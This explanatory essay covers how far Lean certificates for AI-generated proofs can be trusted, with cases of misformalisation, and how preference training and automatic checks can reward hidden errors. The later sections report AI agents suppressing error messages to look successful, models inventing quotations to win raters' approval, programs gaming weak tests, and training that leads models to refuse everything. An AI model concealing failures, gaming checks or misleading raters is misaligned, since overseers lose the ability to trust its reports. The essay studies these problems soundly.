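If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms.

Kernels do have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built `con-leche`, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

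Even a perfect kernel could not check whether a formal statement means what was intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes translation into Lean as a specification task, in which the result has to compile and also preserve the intended mathematics.

Lean's acceptance of a proof is also weak evidence that a prose proof published with the Lean code is correct. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had GPT-5 write proofs in prose and then translate them into Lean. A person compared the premises and conclusion of the two versions, and Lean checked the rest. Le Duc and Liberti point out that this procedure validates only the Lean proof. The prose version could contain a false step that the translation happened to avoid.

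Le Duc and Liberti thought Lean was unlikely to accept a proof with the wrong premises, but they expected people to find such a proof very hard to notice, because readers trust a proof labelled as formally certified. Although the human only had to compare premises and conclusions, the formalisation stage took much longer than they had planned.

### Formal statements that miss the intended meaning

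A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal statement it stands for. Suppose someone claims that n² − 4n + 4 is never 0 when n is a whole number. The claim is false, because the expression equals (n − 2)², which is 0 when n is 2. A model translates it into Lean as follows:

`∀ n : ℕ, n^2 - 4*n + 4 ≠ 0`

The symbols match the English one by one, with `∀ n : ℕ` meaning "for every natural number n". But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers must return a natural number, so it returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, as with 0 − 1.

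| n | n² − 4n + 4 in ordinary arithmetic | Value in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 |

In Lean, n² − 4n is at least 0 for every natural number n, so n² − 4n + 4 is always at least 4. The formal statement is true and has a short, valid proof that uses only the standard axioms. Someone who saw the English claim beside a Lean certificate would believe something false. Replacing `ℕ` with `ℤ`, the type of integers, restores ordinary subtraction and makes the formal statement false, like the English claim.

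A misformalisation can also turn a true statement into a false one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean uses `ℕ` for all four numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

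This mistake is less dangerous when the goal is a proof, because nobody will find one. It matters more when a disproof also counts as success, as in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A system given Buzzard's faulty version could correctly disprove it in one line.

Contradictory assumptions make anything provable. For example, a theorem might be about every function f from the natural numbers to the natural numbers that always decreases, so that f(0) > f(1) > f(2) and so on. No such function exists. If f(0) is 5, then f(5) is at most 0, so f(6) would have to be negative. Lean will therefore accept a proof that f(3) = 1000 for every such function, and also a proof that f(3) ≠ 1000. Both are true only because there is no such function that could be a counterexample. Checking the list of axioms doesn't reveal the problem, because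 the contradiction is in the theorem's assumptions.

A formal proof can also prove the wrong statement because a definition is faulty. *MENTA v6* (2025), a post on the Lean community's forum, announced a formal result about the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Within five minutes, another member pointed to a line whose comment labelled it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A search for `sorry` doesn't find a definition that compiles but defines the wrong thing.

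Sometimes the error is in the informal statement, as with Erdős problem 75, where Feng and colleagues traced the flaw to Erdős's own paper. A faithful Lean translation of the printed problem would have contained the same flaw, and the kernel would have accepted a correct solution to the flawed problem. The Lean code would have matched Erdős's paper, so only someone who could tell what Erdős had meant to ask would have noticed the error.

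### OpenAI's 372 problems

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, described earlier for its three withdrawn manuscripts, was a large test of how far Lean certificates can be trusted. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%.

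Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals (about 42%) had been formalised in Lean. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A month later, Buzzard gave a lower count. In the post on Xena, he counted 290 theorems with Lean code and reported that in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, and if each belongs to a different manuscript, roughly 35% of the 722 manuscripts have Lean code for their main result.

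One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The paper presents a proof of the full conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a weaker but still impressive result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a paper and a certificate side by side could assume that it does.

Buzzard wrote that people had not yet carried out the checks systematically for many of the other papers. He had no reason to expect any to fail.

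The withdrawals allow only a weak comparison between certified and uncertified results. Three of about 422 uncertified manuscripts, which lacked Lean code, were withdrawn, compared with none of about 300 certified ones. But a single sign error caused all three withdrawals, so they count as one event. An error in one of the 722 manuscripts, chosen at random, would be in an uncertified one 58% of the time. The 14 manuscripts that OpenAI repaired don't improve the comparison, because that total isn't broken down by whether a manuscript had Lean code.

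The kernel's type checking is a better reason than these counts to trust the certified proofs more. A sign error that invalidates a step produces a term of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects. Certification should therefore nearly eliminate this kind of mistake but leave misformalisation as likely as before.

Some formal statements are easy to check. One manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues say leaves "little room for rigging". Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis implied the same result by a separate route.

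### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and he chose not to publish a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages. Referees could not have checked such a proof in the usual way, but with Lean they had to establish that the code was valid and that its last theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis.

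The statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. The statement is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value at 1, much as it assigns one to 0 − 1.

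Within a day, volunteers had answered four questions that Buzzard had set out the week before, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result:

1. **Is the statement right?** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
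3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, including `con-leche`.

Compiling the code can itself be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

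Maier describes further checks, which found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`, and that the archive's copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The Mathlib comparison matters because an author could change what a statement means without changing its wording, by editing a definition it relies on.

Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. Someone unsure about Mathlib's zeta function can check this statement instead, since it uses only divisors, logarithms and two constants. They can also test the inequality at n = 5040, where it should fail. It does, because the divisors add up to 19,344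 and the right-hand side is about 19,237.

The name given to a certified theorem can suggest more than was proved. Alpöge's code also proves the "generalised Riemann hypothesis", but only for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name for broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The published proof ran to tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it.

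The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise it in Lean in autumn 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. The papers' referees and decades of later readers had missed them. A reader who knows the field can pass over a small slip because the intended argument is clear, but a formal proof has to contain a version of the argument that works.

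The formal statement is much harder to audit than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from this library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard wrote on November 12 that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it was right.

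That evidence is good against a definition that describes the wrong group, because a real simple group would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. It doesn't work against a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. A person could rule this out by confirming that each entry describes only the groups it should, which is probably easier than checking every detail of its construction.

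Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work. They had been less impressed in May, when Meta published a formalisation of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be "riddled with errors".

### Auditing a statement

The work an audit takes depends more on how many unvetted definitions the auditor must read than on the length of the proof.

| Formal statement | To read beyond Mathlib |
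|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| No zeros of zeta above 7/8 (OpenAI) | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (draft statement) | Over 10,000 lines |

Auditors can ask for the formal statement in a separate file. Rute (2025) argued in a forum discussion for such "challenge files", which import nothing outside Mathlib and give everyone a clear target. The tool Comparator can then confirm that a huge proof ends in the same theorem, so the auditor has to read only the short file. However, Comparator cannot check whether the formal statement matches the English one.

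It also helps to settle on the statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,615 statements in Lean, including 1,029 open conjectures. A system that attempts one of these cannot substitute an easier version. The Lean statement may still contain a mistake, and a surprisingly easy proof of an old conjecture is a good reason to look for one.

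To catch some of these mistakes, a second person can translate the English without seeing the first translation, and someone can then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. If one person had used `ℕ` for the claim about n² − 4n + 4 and the other `ℤ`, the attempt would fail, but if both had used `ℕ`, it would succeed and the error would remain.

Test cases take less work. Setting n to 2 exposes that error, and setting every base to 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem with many assumptions, the most useful test is to construct one object that satisfies all of them. Anyone who tried this for the always-decreasing function would find that no such function exists. As with software, passing a few tests doesn't prove that a statement is right.

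Language models can also help by suggesting test cases or scoring how well a formal statement matches the English. Jiang and colleagues note that such a score may reduce review work but does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

A famous theorem is usually easier to audit. Many people know exactly what the correct statement is, and more people volunteer to check the proof. The definitions are more likely to be in Mathlib, where other proofs already use them, and mathematicians have often worked out the theorem's consequences and equivalent forms, such as Robin's inequality for the Riemann hypothesis. For an obscure result in a new area, the AI may have written the definitions along with the proof, and the few specialists who could judge them may not read Lean. But even a famous theorem can need long definitions, as the classification of finite simple groups and the Hodge conjecture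 do.

Several groups now want to formalise all of mathematics quickly, and most of the results involved will be obscure. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a badly run effort would probably do "lasting damage". Errors in a library's definitions are especially harmful because they change the meaning of every later theorem that uses those definitions, and the kernel will accept those theorems too.

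## Why training on approval could favour hidden errors

In preference training, developers use people's judgments to train models. If raters usually miss a certain kind of error, such as `pstdev` where the code needs `stdev`, training does little to discourage it and may make it more common.

This worry combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What to compare before and after training |
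|---|---|
| A larger share of the remaining errors are hidden | The errors, sorted by whether raters notice them |
| Hidden errors become more frequent | Hidden errors per 100 answers to the same questions |
| Accuracy falls | Correct answers, judged by something more reliable than the raters |

A model can become much more accurate while a growing share of its errors are hidden, so even if most of its remaining errors are hidden, that doesn't show that training made it worse.

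### Which errors survive approval

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and raters approve most of the correct ones, few of the visible errors and most of the hidden errors.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Approval rate, % | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 95 | 57 |
| Visible error | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden error | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Of the 75 approved answers, 18 are wrong, so the raters have reduced the error rate from 40% to 24%. But 16 of those 18 errors (89%) are hidden, compared with half of the original errors.

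This result follows almost directly from the definition of a hidden error, provided that the same or similar raters do the approving. It also makes the remaining errors harder to estimate. Someone who counted only the errors they noticed would see them fall from 20% of answers to under 3%. Hidden errors would have risen slightly, from 20% to 21%, because raters approve them a little more often than the average answer.

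### When hidden errors become more frequent

Preference training adjusts the probability of each answer instead of simply discarding the ones raters reject. In the usual formulation, it maximises

average reward − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. It is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. A smaller β penalises drift less, so training changes the model more.

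At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so reward − β ln(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the standard optimum:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / average weight.

The *weight* of an answer is exp(reward/β), and the average is over the starting model's answers. The table uses the approval rate as the reward and sets β to 0.25. It compares the first example with a hard task where 10% of the starting model's answers are correct. Real reward models score answers on other scales, so the numbers are only illustrative.

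| Kind of answer | Weight | First task, before and after, % | Hard task, before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.7 | 60 → 84 | 10 → 35 |
| Visible error | 1.5 | 20 → 1 | 60 → 7 |
| Hidden error | 24.5 | 20 → 15 | 30 → 58 |

On the first task, hidden errors become less frequent. On the hard task they nearly double, even though accuracy more than triples. The raters are equally easy to fool on both tasks, and only the starting mix of answers differs. The hard task starts with few correct answers, so most of the probability taken from visible errors goes to hidden errors.

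A class of answers grows if its weight exceeds the average weight. Hidden errors have a weight of 24.5, which is below the average of 32.0 on the first task but above the average of 12.7 on the hard one, so they grow on the hard task. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. The paper is about models that agree with users' false beliefs, but the theorem applies to any class of answers.

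If rewards vary within a class, the condition depends on the average weight of its answers, which can differ greatly from the weight calculated from its average reward. Suppose raters approve every correct answer 70% of the time. They approve one in ten errors every time and the rest half the time, so the average approval rate for errors is 55%. At β = 0.25, correct answers have the higher average weight, 16.4 against 12.1. At β = 0.1, where training is stronger, errors have the higher average weight, about 2,340 against 1,100. Stronger training can therefore favour a class of errors because a few of them are unusually convincing.

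Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost never produces the class in question, or almost always does. Training of this kind reweights answers the model already gives, so a model that almost always gives the right answer has few errors to amplify.

### When accuracy falls

Accuracy falls only if correct answers have less than the average weight, which requires raters to prefer some wrong answers to correct ones. Raters could do this if a faulty proof is easier to follow than a correct one, or if the honest answer is "I don't know" and the alternative is a precise, invented date.

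Even then, accuracy may rise at first. The table uses the first task again but with two of the approval rates swapped, so that raters approve 80% of correct answers and 95% of hidden errors.

| Training pressure | Accuracy with original rates, % | Accuracy with swapped rates, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 |
| β = 0.25 | 84 | 61 |
| β = 0.1 | 93 | 40 |
| β = 0.05 | 98 | 13 |

With the swapped rates, light training removes slightly more visible errors than it adds hidden ones, so accuracy rises slightly. Once the visible errors are nearly gone, further training can raise approval only by replacing correct answers with hidden errors. A developer who measured accuracy early in training could conclude that the raters' preferences were harmless.

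### Raters who see only part of the work

So far the approval rates have been assumptions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead derive raters' preferences for a common situation in which raters see only part of what an agent did. For example, a rater might read the agent's log without inspecting the machine it worked on.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater compares two records of an agent's work. For each record, the rater assigns probabilities to the events that could have produced it and uses them to average the value of those events. The usual preference formula then converts these averages into the chance that the rater chooses each record. They assume that the same events always produce the same record, that the rater's values stay fixed, and that developers can collect unlimited comparisons. The training procedure treats each choice as though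 the rater had seen everything.

Training then favours whatever looks best in the record. For any behaviour,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater overvalues and undervalues the agent's work. Suppose training produces behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worth less. Apparent value must then have risen relative to true value, so the overestimate grew, the underestimate shrank, or both. Lang and colleagues call a growing overestimate *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when the agent reduces the underestimate at the expense of real value. Neither term implies that the model intends to deceive anyone.

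In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress any error messages. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 3, a reported failure −1, a concealed failure −2, and not trying 0. A normal installation is then worth 1 on average, while one with suppressed messages is worth 0.5.

If a log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have failed and the agent concealed the failure. If the rater thinks concealment is 10% likely, such a log looks worth −0.2. Suppressing messages then looks worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 1.4, compared with 1 for a normal installation, so training teaches the agent to suppress them. Only a rater who thought concealment at least 50% likely would stop favouring suppression. In the earlier calculations, training changed how common each kind of answer was, but here the agent turns a visible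 error into a hidden one.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log. A rater who distrusts silence will reward the log, even if they would prefer not to read it and the work is no better.

The theorem describes the behaviour that scores best on the training procedure's own measure, but real training may not produce that behaviour. The theorem also has an exception, because apparent and true value would agree on average if the rater reasoned perfectly from exact knowledge of how often the agent concealed failures.

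The theory concerns missing information, so it fits agents better than proofs. A referee who reads every line of a proof and overlooks the false step had all the information needed to find it. The theory covers a hurried referee only if we treat the steps they skimmed as unseen.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Tests can also encourage plausible errors. Right-or-wrong marking gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining.

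Test scores can contribute to hallucinations because developers use them to choose data, model designs and training methods. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't cause hallucinations directly.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right then has an expected score from answering of

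q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) First Proof's penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

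A test can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the question, because the right threshold depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong expansion of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift.

They also show how ordinary marking, which counts only accuracy, can discourage a useful safeguard. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score under a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

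A penalty for wrong answers works only if raters recognise them as wrong. Suppose raters approve 80% of hidden errors, as before, and an answer earns 1 point if approved and loses 3 if rejected. A guess that is certain to be wrong, but in a hidden way, still earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model would do better to guess than to abstain.

Researchers have also used these penalties in training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one method with a fixed penalty of 1 and another that trains a separate model for each penalty. But such training can teach a model to refuse everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified class of models in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

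Suppose a model faces 100 questions with a threshold of 75%. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them and a 30% chance on the other 60. If it answers everything, it gains an average of 0.6 points on each of the 40 and loses an average of 1.8 on each of the 60, for a total of −84. Abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the 40 scores 24. If the same parameters affect the decision to answer on every question, training on the 60 bad questions can also lower the answer rate on the 40 good ones. The average score rises towards zero, so training appears to be working. Once the model rarely answers, it gets little evidence that answering can raise its score, and the drift penalty becomes too weak to restore the answer rate.

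A common training method makes the problem worse by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts. If only one attempt in a group contains an answer, a gain of 1 and a loss of 3 have equally strong effects, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. *KARL* (2026) reports excessive abstention with fixed penalties and none with right-or-wrong rewards. Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence accurately. The deployed system would then withhold answers that fell below the confidence threshold.

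### Automatic checks as rewards

When a program checks answers to set the reward, training favours the errors that the program misses. For example, if the reward depends only on whether a reference exists, a model gets the same reward for citing a real paper that doesn't support its claim as for citing one that does.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, write that this kind of training inherits the errors of its check. They describe checks in mathematics and code as exact. This is close to true of a proof checker given the right formal statement, but the audits of SWE-bench showed that it isn't true of software tests.

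Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 85% fail. Passing programs earn 1 and failing ones 0. With β = 0.25, training raises the share of correct programs to 60%, but it also raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 30%. Both shares grow by the same factor because both kinds of program earn the same reward. The ratio therefore stays at two to one, and accuracy can't exceed two thirds however strong the training is.

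Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating more programs until one passes can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong.

Across several tasks, the share of passing programs that are wrong can rise even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose a model attempts an easy task and a hard one equally often:

| Task | Correct before training, % | Wrong but passes, % | Passing programs that are wrong, % |
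|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 1 | 4 | 80 |

Before training, most passing programs come from the easy task, so only about 6% of passing programs are wrong. If training makes nearly every program pass, half of the passing programs come from the hard task, and about 41% of all passing programs are wrong. Overall accuracy still rises, from about 40% to 59%.

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task also changes its answers on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) analyse the consequences in *Wrong the Same Way*. When the check accepts a particular wrong answer on one task, that answer becomes more likely on other tasks too, and when the check rejects it, it becomes less likely. Roughly, the wrong answer gains on the correct one if it passes the check at a higher rate than the model's answers overall. Since the overall pass rate rises during training,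 the model may first learn an error and later unlearn it.

An error that the tests miss on task after task, such as mishandling empty input, is more likely to spread than one that slips through once. Developers should fix such gaps in the tests first. In a small experiment by Li and colleagues, two repairs removed the same number of accepted errors, but the resulting accuracies differed by up to 38 percentage points.

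The reward can rise while accuracy falls. If the share of programs that pass rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, then the share of all programs that pass and are correct falls from 54% to 48%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains the model's answers and the check's verdicts, and it would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong.

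Their result applies when nothing else is known about which accepted answers are correct. A programmer who reads the code, or a second set of tests, can supply that information. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers this way and using the results to adjust training, so that accepted errors become less likely and correct answers more likely.

### Better raters, better tools and capable models

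Developers could reverse this trend by hiring better raters, who wouldn't need to catch every error. On the hard task above, hidden errors became more frequent because raters approved 80% of them. With the other rates unchanged, hidden errors would become less frequent if raters approved fewer than about 51%. But catching even half of them can take experts a long time in research mathematics, where refereeing one submission took about one and a half expert-days.

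Ordinary raters who can run code, look up references and read a critic model's objections will notice errors that they would miss by reading alone. Training would then favour errors that raters miss even with these tools, which may be much rarer. However, raters could also reject correct answers if they trusted a critic model's false objections.

For agents, Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters see some of the work in full or question the model about what it did. They also consider correcting the training procedure for what raters believe about the parts they can't see. That correction might not be enough, even if developers knew those beliefs exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from a rater's choices how much the rater would object to the suppression.

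A further reply is that being correct is often the easiest way to win approval. A capable model can more easily sort a list correctly than invent a wrong method that passes careful tests. If raters also prefer correct answers, enough training will favour them. On the hard task, hidden errors rise from 30% to 58% at β = 0.25, but fall to 40% at β = 0.1 and 13% at β = 0.05. Stroebl and colleagues found a related pattern in short programming problems, where programs that passed the tests were less likely to be wrong when they came from stronger models.

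This reply depends on the model producing correct answers often enough for training to reinforce them. If only one in 10,000 answers on the hard task were correct, hidden errors would still make up about 99% of answers at β = 0.05. The model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but only if raters preferred an honest "I don't know" to a convincing wrong answer.

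## Experiments on preference training and convincing errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after preference training. They reported that training made wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at their tasks. A later re-examination of their code found a serious limitation in half of the experiment.

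### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

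Wen and colleagues started with two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate existing answers, then trained it further with a reward. They tried two rewards for reading and one for programming:

- **Task-specific reward (reading):** a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages.
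- **General reward (reading):** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

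The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Three minutes is too short to read most of the passages, since 5,000 tokens of English would take roughly 15 minutes at 250 words a minute.

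| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result for the general reward, reports a 1.8-point fall in correctness. Raters were wrong more than half the time when they judged output from the model trained with the task-specific reward.

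The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions. If about half of all reading answers were wrong throughout, and the acceptance rates for the general reward applied to all the wrong answers, hidden errors rose from about 23 to 35 per 100 answers.

Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the rise either. They used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

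### How the answers changed

Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original model gave a loose argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with invented quotations containing studies, percentages and sums of money. A rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

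Raters had often caught the original model because it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical mistakes were subtler. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so finding the quotation in the text did not show that the answer was right.

The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching than the original model's. Raters found them hard to follow and relied on testing instead. In one example, the mistake in the original model's program was in a clearly separated function, where raters could easily find it. The trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

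The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than chance on the models in this experiment.

As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for actual correctness, which meant giving the right answer in reading or passing all the tests in programming. Correctness rose, and false acceptances increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than further training in general, caused the main result.

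### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of its result. They found two problems with the reading task.

First, the reward models did not receive the passage. They scored each argument using the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The appendix to the original paper lists the same inputs for the task-specific reward model. Without the passage, a reward model can assess how plausible an argument sounds but has little basis for assessing whether it is correct.

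Second, the model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer. It judged that 88.6% in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, but it chose the correct answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full text.

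On most questions, then, the model could only guess and write a persuasive justification. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. Each of their trained models favored one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

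They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also rewrote the instructions to have the model reason before choosing an answer and to tell the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

### What the rerun isolates

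Chandna and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, which removes one change from an experiment to show its effect. They kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the full passages.

| Version | Model | New instructions | Full passages | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | No | No | About 50% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Yes | No | Little better than chance |
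| Corrected | Llama 3.1 | Yes | Yes | 72% |

The last two versions differ only in access to the passages, so the passages account for most of the gain in accuracy. But the researchers gave them to both the model and the reward model, so we can't tell how much each model's access contributed. The model needs the text to find the right answer, and the reward model needs it to reward that answer.

In the ablation, accuracy no longer fell as training went on. Either the newer model or the new instructions could be responsible, because no version changed just one of them. No one tested Llama 2 with full passages, which would often have exceeded its 4,096-token limit.

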